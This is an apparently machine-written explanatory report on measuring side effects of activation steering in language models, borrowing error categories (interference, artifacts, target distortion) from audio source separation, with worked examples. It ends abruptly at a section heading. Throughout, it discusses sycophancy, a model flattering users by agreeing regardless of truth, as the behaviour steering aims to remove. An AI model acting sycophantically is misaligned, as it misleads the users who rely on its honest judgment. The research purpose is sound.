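# Measuring the side effects of activation steering with error categories from signal separation

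## Activation steering and signal separation in brief

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers inside the model while it runs. It needs no retraining, and its effect ends when the editing stops. Signal separation is an older field, concerned mostly with sound, in which researchers try to recover one voice or instrument from a recording of several. People in both fields want to remove something unwanted without changing the rest, but they seldom fully succeed. Separation researchers have a standard way of dividing the resulting error into unwanted sound that stayed in, new sound that the processing created, and damage to the sound they wanted. Steering researchers have no agreed equivalent, and applying these categories to language models is an untested analogy.

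### How a steering vector works

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To pick the next token, it turns each token so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, blocks of computation that run one after another (Google's Gemma 2 27B has 46 of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has 64). The numbers that arise along the way are the model's activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which then serves as input to the next layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, give an equation for layer $\ell$ that comes down to

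$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one position in the text. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at this one. Because the layers only add to $h$, anyone with access to the model can add another term, and every later layer will compute with the altered total.

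Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, makes a good running example. A user who proposes eating only dessert at every meal, and asks for an opinion, gets congratulations from a sycophantic model and a warning about sugar from a franker one. To find a direction in the activations that goes with this habit, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic answer and one that was not. They ran the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the other letter, and recorded the residual stream at that letter. The two prompts differ by a single token, so most of what the recordings have in common cancels on subtraction. Averaging the differences over hundreds of questions then gets rid of much of the noise. The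 result is the steering vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h(q_i,\ \text{sycophantic answer}) - h(q_i,\ \text{other answer})\Big).$$

To steer Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues added a multiple of the vector to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. They did this at every position after the user's prompt. The model's answer called the all-dessert diet a great idea when $\alpha$ was $2$ and declined to recommend it when $\alpha$ was $-2$.

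Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, also built a sycophancy vector, but by a slightly different method. He gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct pairs of contradictory opinions, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, and asked whether it agreed with each. On seven of his 25 topics the model usually agreed with both, which suggests that it was agreeing with the user regardless of the opinion. He then subtracted the average activation before an agreeing answer from the average before a disagreeing one. The resulting vector points away from agreement, so a positive coefficient lowers sycophancy, whereas Panickssery's vector needs a negative coefficient to do so.

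### What the coefficient and the layer control

The sign of the coefficient sets the direction of steering, and its size sets the strength. In Buchan's experiment, the model agreed with the user on the seven sycophantic topics about 93% of the time before steering, 33% at a coefficient of 1, and 9% at 2. At 4 the output started to collapse, with fewer than 68% of responses still valid. The usable range is therefore limited, and Panickssery and colleagues also capped their coefficients once text quality began to suffer.

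Steering coefficients can't be compared directly across studies, because a coefficient of 2 may have a mild effect in one setup and ruin the model's output in another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) scaled its vectors to length one and used coefficients with a magnitude of about 2000 for Gemma 2 27B but 200 for Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations are much smaller at the chosen layer.

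The choice of layer can determine whether steering works. Of the three layers that Buchan tried, layer 8 gave the largest effect and layer 24 almost none. Panickssery and colleagues swept every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found the peak around layer 13. When they applied the layer-13 vector at other depths, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, possibly because the model has already used the relevant information by then. Researchers usually choose the layer by search. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares five steering methods, tests every second layer between roughly a quarter and four fifths of the way up the model with whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3, and keeps the combination that does best on a validation set.

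Directional ablation works by removal. Let $\hat v$ be the steering vector scaled to length one. The dot product $h\cdot\hat v$ measures how much of that direction the activation contains, and the edit takes out exactly that much:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

A two-coordinate example shows the difference between addition and ablation. Suppose the first coordinate is the sycophancy direction, and two prompts produce the activations (3, 4) and (0.5, 4). Adding $-2\hat v$ turns them into (1, 4) and (−1.5, 4). Both move by the same amount, which makes the second activation's sycophancy component negative. Ablation turns both into (0, 4). It has no coefficient to tune, and it doesn't change activations that have no component along the direction. Because zero isn't necessarily a neutral value, Siu and colleagues also include a variant that sets the component to its average over the contrasting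 examples.

All these results compare the steered model with the unsteered one, meaning the same model on the same input without the intervention. That comparison doesn't show whether the direction mattered, since any vector of the same size might have had a similar effect. Kelkar and colleagues tested this by adding ten random vectors at matching strength and measuring the log-probability of the sycophantic answer minus that of the honest one. On Gemma, the random vectors lowered this difference by only 0.15 on average, far less than the steering vectors did. On Qwen, the random vectors lowered it by 0.76 at one setting and 1.10 at another, with wide scatter, so part of the apparent success there may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Not every model has a usable steering direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failure to find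 one for giving in to a user's pushback.

### Why one push can change two things

In this report, a behaviour is something a model tends to do, such as sycophancy, and a capability is something it can do when a task calls for it, such as answering graduate-level physics questions. Siu and colleagues test both by counting sycophantic responses on one set of prompts and correct answers on several sets of reasoning questions.

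A model can have a capability without showing it in a given reply. Kelkar and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a sycophantic model often encodes the correct answer internally, but a trained preference for agreement overrides it. Ideal steering would remove this override without changing the underlying knowledge.

There are two reasons to expect steering to fall short of the ideal. First, researchers build the vector from a mean difference, which contains everything in which the two sets of examples differ on average, wanted or not. Examples of agreeing and disagreeing differ in flattery but also in plain yes and no, and Buchan found that his vector also made the model less likely to affirm true statements.

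The second reason is geometric. Suppose some later part of the model depends on how much of another direction $f$ is present, a direction that has to do with arithmetic, say. After steering, that amount is

$$f\cdot(h+\alpha v) = f\cdot h + \alpha\,(f\cdot v).$$

Unless $f$ and $v$ are exactly perpendicular, the push for sycophancy also moves the arithmetic reading, and a larger coefficient moves it further. Exact perpendicularity is unlikely if models use superposition, which means storing more features than they have dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Siu and colleagues offer superposition as a candidate explanation for the unintended changes they measure, but say they have not established it. The formula also covers only the first step. Later layers are nonlinear, and Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may affect several features at once or produce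 the desired behaviour through unintended pathways, so achieving that behaviour is little evidence about what else changed.

### Mixtures, sources and estimates

Two people talk at once in front of one microphone. The recording is the mixture, each voice is a source, and whatever a separation system returns for one of the voices is its estimate of that source. In the simplest form, with $t$ for time,

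$$x(t) = s_1(t) + s_2(t) + \text{noise},$$

and the system has to produce an estimate $\hat s_1(t)$ from $x(t)$. Real rooms complicate this, because each voice arrives with its echoes. In their survey of the field, Araki, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *30+ Years of Source Separation Research*, accordingly distinguish the sound as the speaker produced it from its "image" at the microphone, and a system may aim at either.

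With an ordinary recording of a party, nobody can measure exactly how good the estimate is, because nobody has the voices separately. Researchers therefore make the mixtures themselves. They take clean recordings of single speakers, often from existing speech recognition collections, and add them together with a script. Araki and colleagues describe several standard datasets of this kind. Since the researchers have the true source, they can subtract it from the estimate to get the error at every instant, $e(t) = \hat s_1(t) - s_1(t)$. This doesn't require a listener, and the only judgment involved is what to count as the true source.

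To turn this into a score, researchers compare energies, the energy of a signal being the sum of its squared values. They state the ratio in decibels (dB):

$$10\,\log_{10}\frac{\text{energy of the wanted signal}}{\text{energy of the error}}.$$

A score of 0 dB means that the wanted signal and the error have equal energy. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the energy of the error, and at 20 dB a hundred times. Below 0 dB, the error has more energy than the signal. If the wanted signal stays the same, each 10 dB increase cuts the error's energy to a tenth.

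Araki and colleagues recall that in the 2000s, signal separation research groups often used their own data and criteria, which made objective comparison difficult. From 2007 on, a series of public evaluation campaigns supplied common data and metrics, including separate measures of leftover interference and artifacts.

### Scoring a steered model

Steering has no reference output to compare results against. When a researcher steers a model away from sycophancy, for example, no one knows what the model would have said with only the sycophancy removed. The unsteered model's replies can't serve as the reference because they contain the sycophancy, which makes them closer to the mixture in signal separation than to the clean source. Researchers therefore use substitutes, and two of them are common.

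One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from another, $P$, as $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. It is zero when the two are identical. In steering, the distributions are usually the probabilities that the unsteered and steered models give to each possible next token. In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues discard any combination of layer and coefficient whose average KL divergence on a set of ordinary, harmless instructions exceeds 0.1. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether the change is an improvement. If steering moves a model from 90% "yes" to 50% "yes", the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), whether the user had just claimed that the Earth is flat or that it is round.

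The other substitute is a language-model judge, a second model that reads an output and scores it against written instructions. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the steered behaviour they showed, and noted that such ratings can depend on the wording of the request. A judge's reliability depends on the question. Siu and colleagues compared their judges with human raters using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.92 on whether a model had refused a request and 0.86 on whether a factual answer was right. For prompts that test sycophancy and similar social behaviours, they cited an average of 0.71 from earlier work and advised reading those results as trends.

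Tools like these let a researcher measure many changes, but summarizing them can hide important differences. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes the usual practice as checking a few hand-picked metrics after steering. Siu and colleagues test much more broadly and publish the results of each test, but their headline figure, entanglement, is the square root of the average squared change across all tests outside the target. Squaring discards the sign. If nothing else changes, a model gets the same entanglement whether it loses ten points on a reasoning test, gains ten points on that test, or becomes ten points more sycophantic, though a user would hardly regard these as the same outcome.

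## How separation research splits an error into parts

Steering researchers who compress all side effects into one entanglement score face a problem that audio researchers had twenty years ago. The usual measures of separation quality combined every error in a single number. Vincent, Gribonval and Févotte (2006), in *Performance Measurement in Blind Audio Source Separation*, proposed scoring each kind of error separately. ("Blind" means that the system has little prior information about the sources or the way they combine in the recording.)

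In one of their tests, they ran a method called DUET on a stereo mixture of a cello, drums and a piano, and compared its estimate of the cello with the real one. The ratio of wanted signal to total error was 2 dB, which is poor. The ratio of wanted signal to leftover drums and piano was 15 dB, and the ratio of wanted signal to artifacts, in this case a burbling noise, was 3 dB. Nearly all of the error came from the processing itself, but somebody who had only the first figure might have worked on removing more of the drums.

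To compute such scores, researchers need the true signals and must choose the permitted changes, such as a change of volume, that won't count as errors. They don't need to know how the separation system works, so they can apply the same scores to any system.

### What a projection measures

A digital recording is a list of numbers, one per sample, so we can treat it as a vector, like a model's activations. The inner product $\langle a, b\rangle$ of two recordings multiplies them sample by sample and adds the results. It is zero when the recordings are perpendicular (orthogonal), which roughly means that neither contains any of the other.

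Projecting an output $\hat s$ onto a source $s$ means finding the multiple of $s$ that comes closest to $\hat s$:

$$P_s\hat s = \frac{\langle \hat s, s\rangle}{\|s\|^2}\,s,$$

where $\|s\|^2$ is the energy of $s$. The remainder, $\hat s - P_s\hat s$, is perpendicular to $s$, so no louder or softer copy of $s$ could account for any more of the output. Directional ablation keeps only this remainder, but in error measurement both pieces are of interest.

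One can also project the output onto several signals together, by finding the sum of their multiples that comes closest to it. The remainder is then perpendicular to every signal. If the signals are perpendicular to each other, this is the same as projecting onto each one and adding the results. If they overlap, the multiples depend on one another, and the computer has to solve a set of linear equations built from the signals' inner products. The *BSS_EVAL Toolbox User Guide* (Févotte, Gribonval and Vincent, 2005) warns that the projection won't work properly if two sources are identical, because then there is no unique way to divide the output between them.

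### Four parts and their ratios

The 2006 method projects the output onto a growing set of reference signals. It begins with the wanted source, then adds the other sources, then the noise that the microphones picked up. Each step explains a little more of the output, and what a step adds is one part of the decomposition:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_{\text{target}} &= P_{\text{wanted}}\,\hat s\\
e_{\text{interf}} &= P_{\text{all sources}}\,\hat s - P_{\text{wanted}}\,\hat s\\
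e_{\text{noise}} &= P_{\text{all sources, noise}}\,\hat s - P_{\text{all sources}}\,\hat s\\
e_{\text{artif}} &= \hat s - P_{\text{all sources, noise}}\,\hat s
\end{aligned}$$

The four parts add up to $\hat s$ exactly, because each line subtracts the projection that the previous line added. They are also perpendicular to each other, so their energies add up to the energy of $\hat s$.

The artifact is the error that remains after the other parts are removed. *How Bad Are Artifacts?* (Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the part of the error that no linear combination of speech and noise can produce. The paper calls it unnatural, unlike leftover noise, which a microphone could have recorded in an ordinary room. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2024) extends the distinction to recordings with a second speaker.

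But the artifact term is a leftover category, so it also includes sounds that the processing did not create. If the researcher has no recording of the noise, the toolbox skips the noise step, and any noise in the output counts as an artifact. The same happens to a source missing from the reference list. For professionally produced music, *The 2008 Signal Separation Evaluation Campaign* (Vincent, Araki and Bofill, 2009) counted leakage as interference only if it came from a source that the systems were supposed to extract. Leakage from the other instruments counted as artifacts. Whether an unwanted sound counts as left over from the mixture or newly created therefore depends partly on how complete the references are.

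The scores are ratios of these energies in decibels. With $E_T$, $E_I$, $E_N$ and $E_A$ for the energies of the target, interference, noise and artifact parts,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SDR} &= 10\log_{10}\frac{E_T}{E_I+E_N+E_A}\\[4pt]
\text{SIR} &= 10\log_{10}\frac{E_T}{E_I}\\[4pt]
\text{SAR} &= 10\log_{10}\frac{E_T+E_I+E_N}{E_A}
\end{aligned}$$

The source to distortion ratio (SDR) covers the total error. The source to interferences ratio (SIR) covers what remains of the other sources, and the sources to artifacts ratio (SAR) covers artifacts. A fourth ratio covers noise. Higher is better for all four.

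The word "sources" in SAR is plural because the numerator contains the interference and the noise as well as the target. Vincent and colleagues chose this numerator so that SAR would not depend on SIR. They defend the equivalent choice for the noise ratio with the example of an output that is almost entirely the wrong source, plus a faint trace of the right one and equally faint noise. A listener would hardly notice the noise. Comparing it with only the faint target would give about 0 dB, which wrongly suggests a serious noise problem, whereas comparing it with everything else in the output gives a very high ratio.

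*XVAE-WMT* (2026), which separates heart sounds from lung sounds, still uses these formulas unchanged. It also averages SDR, SIR and SAR into one score. That average counts interference and artifacts twice, once in their own ratios and once in SDR, and hides the distinction the ratios were meant to show.

### Damage to the wanted signal

None of the four parts is specifically for damage to the target. If the damage is a permitted change, it is included in $s_{\text{target}}$ and isn't penalized. Otherwise, it counts as an artifact. Févotte and colleagues write that the artifact term may contain musical noise from the algorithm, or simply deformations "that are not allowed".

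Suppose that only a change of volume is permitted, and that a system returns the wanted voice $s$ perfectly in the second half of a recording but is silent in the first half. If the voice is equally loud in both halves, the multiple of $s$ closest to the output is $0.5\,s$. The remainder is $-0.5\,s$ in the first half and $+0.5\,s$ in the second. If the other sources are unrelated to the voice in each half, none of this remainder can be attributed to them, so all of it counts as an artifact. It has the same energy as the target part, so SAR is 0 dB. A very noisy system would get the same score, even though this system added nothing and only left out half of the voice.

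The 2006 tests showed a similar effect with real algorithms. Vincent and colleagues mixed a cello and drums through simulated echoes, and one method returned the cello with its echoes, as the first microphone would have picked it up. When they allowed only a volume change, SAR was −10 dB. When they also allowed filtering, which covers short echoes and changes of tone, SAR for the same output was 19 dB, while the interference score changed only from 7 to 6 dB.

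The next year, a public evaluation campaign gave target distortion a term of its own. Vincent, Sawada and colleagues (2007), in *First Stereo Audio Source Separation Evaluation Campaign*, asked participants to recover each source's image at the microphones. Since the image already includes the echoes and the volume, there was no longer any reason to permit changes to either. The decomposition became

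$$\hat s = s + e_{\text{spat}} + e_{\text{interf}} + e_{\text{artif}}, \qquad e_{\text{spat}} = P_{\text{wanted}}\,\hat s - s,$$

where $s$ is now the true image, unaltered, and the two remaining error terms come from the same successive projections as before. The new term, spatial distortion, is the difference between the version of the source that is present in the output and the version that should have been. Its ratio is the source image to spatial distortion ratio:

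$$\text{ISR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|e_{\text{spat}}\|^2}.$$

In that campaign, the new ratio helped explain why one of the fifteen algorithms had a very poor SDR of −23.4 dB on the simplest mixtures. The algorithm's SIR of 12.8 dB was close to the typical 13 dB, and its SAR of 5.9 dB was also typical. Only its ISR was unusually low, at −21.8 dB, which the organisers traced to a scaling mistake. For a single signal, that ISR would correspond to an output about 13 times too loud, so turning down the volume would have corrected most of the error.

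The resulting split into target distortion, interference and artifacts became standard. *Referenceless Performance Evaluation of Audio Source Separation Using Deep Neural Networks* (Grais, Wierstorf and colleagues, 2018) summarises the toolbox in these terms. In *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Audio Source Separation*, Emiya, Vincent and colleagues (2011) had listeners rate the three kinds of error separately. In steering, the plausible counterparts are capability loss, leftover harm and added side effects.

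The campaign's SDR still combines all three errors with equal weight. Vincent and colleagues call this choice "arbitrary" and say the weights should depend on the application. A hearing aid should avoid gurgling artifacts even if more interference gets through. Spatial distortion seldom matters, but it does in karaoke, where subtracting a slightly distorted voice from the song leaves some of the voice behind.

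However, the new term $e_{\text{spat}}$ covers only damage to the target that can be described by a filter up to 512 samples (32 milliseconds) long that stays the same throughout the recording, because the projection onto the wanted source allowed only such filters. For the system that was silent in the first half, the projection is still roughly $0.5\,s$, so $e_{\text{spat}}$ is $-0.5\,s$ and ISR is 6 dB. The remainder that alternates in sign is as large as before and still counts as an artifact, so half of the error energy is now counted as damage to the target.

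### A worked example

Take two sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a third signal $u$ that appears in neither. All three have energy 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The system was supposed to return $s_1$, and it returned

$$\hat s = 0.9\,s_1 + 0.2\,s_2 + 0.3\,u.$$

If the decomposition allows a change of volume, the target part is $0.9\,s_1$, the interference is $0.2\,s_2$ and the artifact is $0.3\,u$. Their energies are 0.81, 0.04 and 0.09.

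For cases like this, many researchers now use the scale-invariant ratios from Le Roux and colleagues (2018), *SDR – Half-Baked or Well Done?*. The only permitted change is one constant factor for the whole recording, and all three ratios have the same numerator:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SI-SDR} &= 10\log_{10}\frac{E_T}{E_I+E_A}\\[4pt]
\text{SI-SIR} &= 10\log_{10}\frac{E_T}{E_I}\\[4pt]
\text{SI-SAR} &= 10\log_{10}\frac{E_T}{E_A}
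\end{aligned}$$

In the example, SI-SIR is $10\log_{10}(0.81/0.04)$, or 13.1 dB, SI-SAR is $10\log_{10}(0.81/0.09)$, or 9.5 dB, and SI-SDR is $10\log_{10}(0.81/0.13)$, or 7.9 dB. The artifact error is larger than the interference error, and SI-SDR is the lowest of the three ratios because it counts both.

Decibels don't add, but the underlying fractions do. Interference amounts to 0.04/0.81 of the target's energy and artifacts to 0.09/0.81, which together make 0.13/0.81. Written in terms of the scores, this is the identity

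$$10^{-\text{SI-SDR}/10} = 10^{-\text{SI-SIR}/10} + 10^{-\text{SI-SAR}/10}.$$

With the numbers above, 0.160 = 0.049 + 0.111, so any two of the three scores determine the third. The 2006 ratios have no such simple relationship, because SAR has a different numerator.

That numerator also has an odd consequence. Suppose the system leaves in more of the wrong source, so that the output is $0.9\,s_1 + 0.8\,s_2 + 0.3\,u$, but the artifact does not change.

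| Score (dB) | With $0.2\,s_2$ | With $0.8\,s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SIR and SI-SIR | 13.1 | 1.0 |
| SI-SAR | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| SAR (2006) | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| SDR and SI-SDR | 7.9 | 0.5 |

The original SAR improves by more than 2 dB because the additional interference makes its numerator larger, while SI-SAR doesn't change. Le Roux and colleagues criticise the older definition for this reason, although it measures what its inventors intended, the artifacts' share of the whole output. Scheibler (2021), in *SDR — Medium Rare with Fast Computations*, points out that SAR doesn't depend on which source was wanted, so a system that returned a flawless copy of the wrong voice would have a perfect SAR.

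People can raise SAR on purpose in this way. Iwamoto and colleagues prove that mixing some of the unprocessed recording back into the output increases SAR whenever the output and the recording have a positive inner product, as they nearly always do. The artifact term does not change. In the extreme case, a system that returns its input unchanged has no artifacts, so its SAR and SI-SAR are both infinite. Ochiai and colleagues suspect that this is why training a network on SAR alone was unstable in their preliminary experiments. An artifact score should therefore be reported with an interference score. The same would hold for steering, because a coefficient of zero causes no side effects but also removes no harm.

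The image version permits no volume change, so for the first output it also counts the missing tenth of $s_1$ as an error. This error has an energy of 0.01, which gives an ISR of 20 dB. The total SDR is $10\log_{10}(1/0.14)$, or 8.5 dB. This is higher than the 7.9 dB above, despite the extra error, because the numerator is the full energy of the true source. SDR values from different versions therefore aren't comparable, even for the same output.

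### When the sources resemble each other

So far the sources have been perpendicular. The 2006 cello and drums recordings were nearly perpendicular, with a correlation of −0.0055, and the order of the projections made little difference. When sources overlap, the order can matter a great deal, because the procedure, which Vincent and colleagues call "greedy", projects onto the wanted source first and assigns it all the energy that this projection captures.

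Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ again have energy 1, but with an inner product of 0.5. The system should return $s_1$ and returns $s_2$ instead, with nothing of its own added. Projecting this output onto $s_1$ gives $0.5\,s_1$, with an energy of 0.25. The method treats this as target, although the system did not recover any of $s_1$. The rest, $s_2 - 0.5\,s_1$, has an energy of 0.75 and counts as interference. The SDR is

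$$10\log_{10}\frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx -4.8\ \text{dB}.$$

With perpendicular sources, the same mistake would have scored minus infinity.

Scheibler gives a formula that makes the pattern clear. If only a volume change is permitted, SDR depends on nothing but the angle between the output and the wanted source. With $c$ for the squared cosine of that angle,

$$\text{SDR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

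When the output contains only the wrong source, the cosine is the correlation $\rho$ between the two sources, so $c = \rho^2$. The wrong source scores about −20 dB at a correlation of 0.1 and −4.8 dB at 0.5. The score becomes positive just above 0.7 and reaches 6.3 dB at 0.9, which would look like a mediocre success. SI-SDR behaves the same way because it starts with the same projection.

Correlation between the sources also makes partial leakage look smaller than it is. Suppose the output is $0.9\,s_1 + 0.2\,s_2 + 0.3\,u$ as before, but the sources now have a correlation of 0.5. The leaked $0.2\,s_2$ then has a component of $0.1\,s_1$, which is counted as target. The target part grows from $0.9\,s_1$ to $1.0\,s_1$, the interference energy falls from 0.04 to 0.03, and SIR rises from 13.1 to 15.2 dB.

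An alternative is to score how much of each source went into the output. If the output were the wrong source, it would contain none of $s_1$ and all of $s_2$, and the score would correctly be minus infinity. But the parts would no longer be perpendicular, so their energies wouldn't add up to the total. Vincent and colleagues also had a perceptual reason for their choice. They assumed that when two sources are similar, listeners assign the shared sound to the source they are listening for. They admit that correlation captures only part of this similarity, since two white noises sound alike even when they are perpendicular.

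*Proposals for Performance Measurement in Source Separation* (Gribonval, Benaroya and colleagues, 2003), which presents an earlier version of the method, states that the criteria are valid even for correlated sources. This is true in the sense that the scores still exist and still add up, but their meaning changes because part of the score now reflects how alike the sources were to begin with. Steering researchers can expect this difficulty often, because the effect of Buchan's sycophancy vector on true statements suggests that unwanted and justified agreement overlap inside the model.

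### Errors that come and go

The projections above use one set of multiples, or one set of filters, for the whole recording. This suits a system that processes the recording the same way from beginning to end. Neural networks' processing changes over the recording, so Le Roux and colleagues doubt whether dividing SDR into SIR and SAR is still informative.

Suppose we change the silent voice example so that a system returns $s_1$ perfectly but lets $s_2$ through at full strength in the second half of the recording. All of the error is leakage, but the projection gives $0.5\,s_2$ throughout the recording, and only that part counts as interference. The other half of the leaked energy doesn't fit a constant level of $s_2$, so it counts as an artifact. With few permitted variations, Vincent and colleagues could hear leakage in both the interference and the artifact terms when they listened to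 them separately.

They offered a version in which the multiples may change from one short stretch of the recording to the next. This fixes the problem but can cause the opposite one. If the multiples have enough freedom to change, combinations of the references can match almost any sound, and the method counts burbling artifacts as interference. Stretches of 200 milliseconds seemed a good compromise to them, based on informal listening, though they said they could not prove it.

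Ivry, Cornell and Watanabe (2025), in *MAPSS*, go further and argue that SDR, SIR and SAR confuse leakage with distortion of the target even when one reads them together. Their alternative does not subtract waveforms. They make 60 to 70 deliberately damaged copies of every true source, for example by clipping it or adding echo, and run all of them through a neural network that was trained on speech. The copies of one source form a cluster in the network's representation. One measure, perceptual match, compares the output's distance from its own reference with the distances of the damaged copies. The other, perceptual separation, is

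$$1 - \frac{A}{A+B},$$

where $A$ is the distance from the output to its own source's cluster and $B$ the distance to the nearest cluster of another source. An output three times as far from the wrong cluster as from the right one would score 0.75. This gives separate scores for leakage and distortion, but there is no third score for sounds that the system invented.

All of these methods require the true sources. Grais and colleagues instead trained a network to predict SAR from the separated sound alone. They used singing voices that 24 algorithms had extracted from songs. When they trained a separate network for each algorithm, the predictions were off by 1.2 dB on average, within a range of about 30 dB. For seven algorithms left out of training, the average error was 2.3 dB. For one of these it was 4.4 dB, and the correlation with the true SAR was only 0.30.

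## Why the reference and the permitted changes decide the score

In the 2006 test with simulated echoes, Vincent and colleagues scored the same estimate of the cello in two ways. Its SDR was −11 dB when they permitted only a change of volume, which means the error had over twelve times the energy of the target part. The SDR was 6 dB when they permitted filtering, which means the target part had four times the energy of the error.

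The estimate came from FICA, which splits the recording into 256 frequency bands, separates the sources in each band, and then matches the pieces that belong together, sometimes wrongly. Vincent and colleagues therefore ran a second version that used the true sources to choose the best pairing. The better pairing raised the cello's SDR from 6 to 10 dB when filtering was permitted. When only a volume change was permitted, the SDR rose just from −11 to −10 dB, because the echoes accounted for most of the error in both versions and obscured the improvement.

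Adding permitted changes never lowers the SDR, because the projection finds the permitted version of the source closest to the output, and having more versions to choose from can't make the closest one farther away. (The cello scored only 3 dB when the filters could change over time, but those filters were 64 samples long instead of 256, so that set did not include the longer filters.) Vincent and colleagues concluded that a performance score only makes sense together with a list of permitted changes, and they declined to recommend one list for every purpose. For example, filtering alters an instrument's timbre, which matters in high-fidelity music, but filtered speech often remains intelligible.

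### Permitting too much or too little

Le Roux and colleagues showed that permitting too many changes can give a badly distorted signal a high score. They took a clean recording of one man speaking and trained a filter to make the recording's SI-SDR as low as possible. The filter learned to remove most of the speech, leaving only a couple of narrow frequency bands. The filtered recording scored −4.7 dB on SI-SDR, which permits only a change of volume, but 11.6 dB on the older SDR, which permits any fixed filter up to 512 samples long.

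This happens because the older SDR adjusts the reference for each output, using the filtered version of the true source that best matches what the system returned. When a system has deleted most frequencies, the best match is a reference with roughly the same frequencies deleted, so the missing speech no longer counts as missing. Two systems that delete different things are scored against different references, and Le Roux and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison unfair.

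They also added faint noise to the recording and removed more and more of its frequencies. SI-SDR fell steadily, but the older SDR stayed between 10 and 15 dB until almost no frequencies were left, and even rose when 40% of them were gone.

Vincent and colleagues hoped that the choice of permitted changes would not affect how algorithms rank, and it did not in the very few tests they ran. Le Roux and colleagues collected published results for speech separation systems, which mostly agree with this. The older SDR is 0.3 to 0.6 dB higher than SI-SDR, and systems with both scores rank in the same order on each. But these were all good systems. Le Roux and colleagues also added noise to one frequency band of a speech recording, as loud as the speech in that band, and then turned the band down by varying amounts. SI-SDR was highest when they turned it down by about half, close to the theoretical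 optimum. The older SDR kept rising until the whole band was gone, including the speech in it. The choice of permitted changes can therefore reverse a ranking when one candidate raises its score by deleting parts of the signal.

Permitting nothing has a loophole of its own. The plain signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the output with the true source exactly as it is. Suppose that a voice $s$ and a noise $n$ are unrelated and have equal energy, and that a system returns the mixture $s+n$ untouched. The error is $n$, and the SNR is 0 dB. If the system instead returns the mixture at half the amplitude, the error is

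$$\tfrac12(s+n) - s = \tfrac12 n - \tfrac12 s,$$

which has only half the energy of $s$. The SNR "improves" by 3 dB, although the system has separated nothing and a listener could undo the change with the volume knob. The SDR for source images, introduced in 2007, is the same ratio and has the same loophole.

SI-SDR is 0 dB for both versions of the mixture. For uses in which volume matters, Le Roux and colleagues propose a scale-dependent SDR, which gives the halved mixture −3 dB. However, this score never falls below −3 dB no matter how much the system amplifies the mixture, so they suggest taking the lower of this score and the plain SNR when both increases and decreases in volume matter.

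### The unsteered model on harmless inputs

Audio researchers have a true source to reshape, but researchers studying a steered model must first choose a stand-in for the reply it should have given. Recent studies use at least four kinds of stand-in.

The easiest reference to obtain is the unsteered model's own output on inputs that need no correction. A request for a bread recipe gives little occasion for sycophancy, so any change sycophancy steering makes to the answer is probably unintended. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use this reference to set the strength of steering. They measure the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered models over 16 tokens on neutral prompts, and adjust the coefficient of every vector they test until the divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11.

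They match the divergence instead of the length of the vectors because, for a small intervention with coefficient $c$ along direction $v$,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F\,v,$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a push in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can thus disturb the output by very different amounts. The formula also implies that doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples the divergence. Luo and colleagues note that their budget depends on the prompts, the number of tokens and the model. A KL divergence of 0.1 in their study is therefore not the same amount of disturbance as the limit of 0.1 in *SteeringSafety*.

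A small KL divergence can also hide a visible change. Suppose the two most likely next tokens have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.25, and steering swaps them. The divergence is only about 0.0004, but a model that always picks the most likely token now writes a different word. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) therefore measures both the KL divergence of unrelated outputs and changes in their ranking.

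Equal disturbance on neutral prompts also doesn't imply equal effects on other prompts. Luo and colleagues tested vectors on Qwen3-14B using questions about sycophancy, and measured how far each vector shifted the difference in logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities) between two answers. The steering vector shifted it by 4.2 on average, while 95% of the random directions with matching divergence on neutral prompts shifted it by less than 2.4.

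Using the unsteered model's outputs as the reference is useful for finding unintended changes, but it can't show how much sycophancy remains, because the unsteered model is also sycophantic on inputs that provoke sycophancy. Even on harmless inputs, the unsteered model's mistakes count as correct.

### The same model under a prompt

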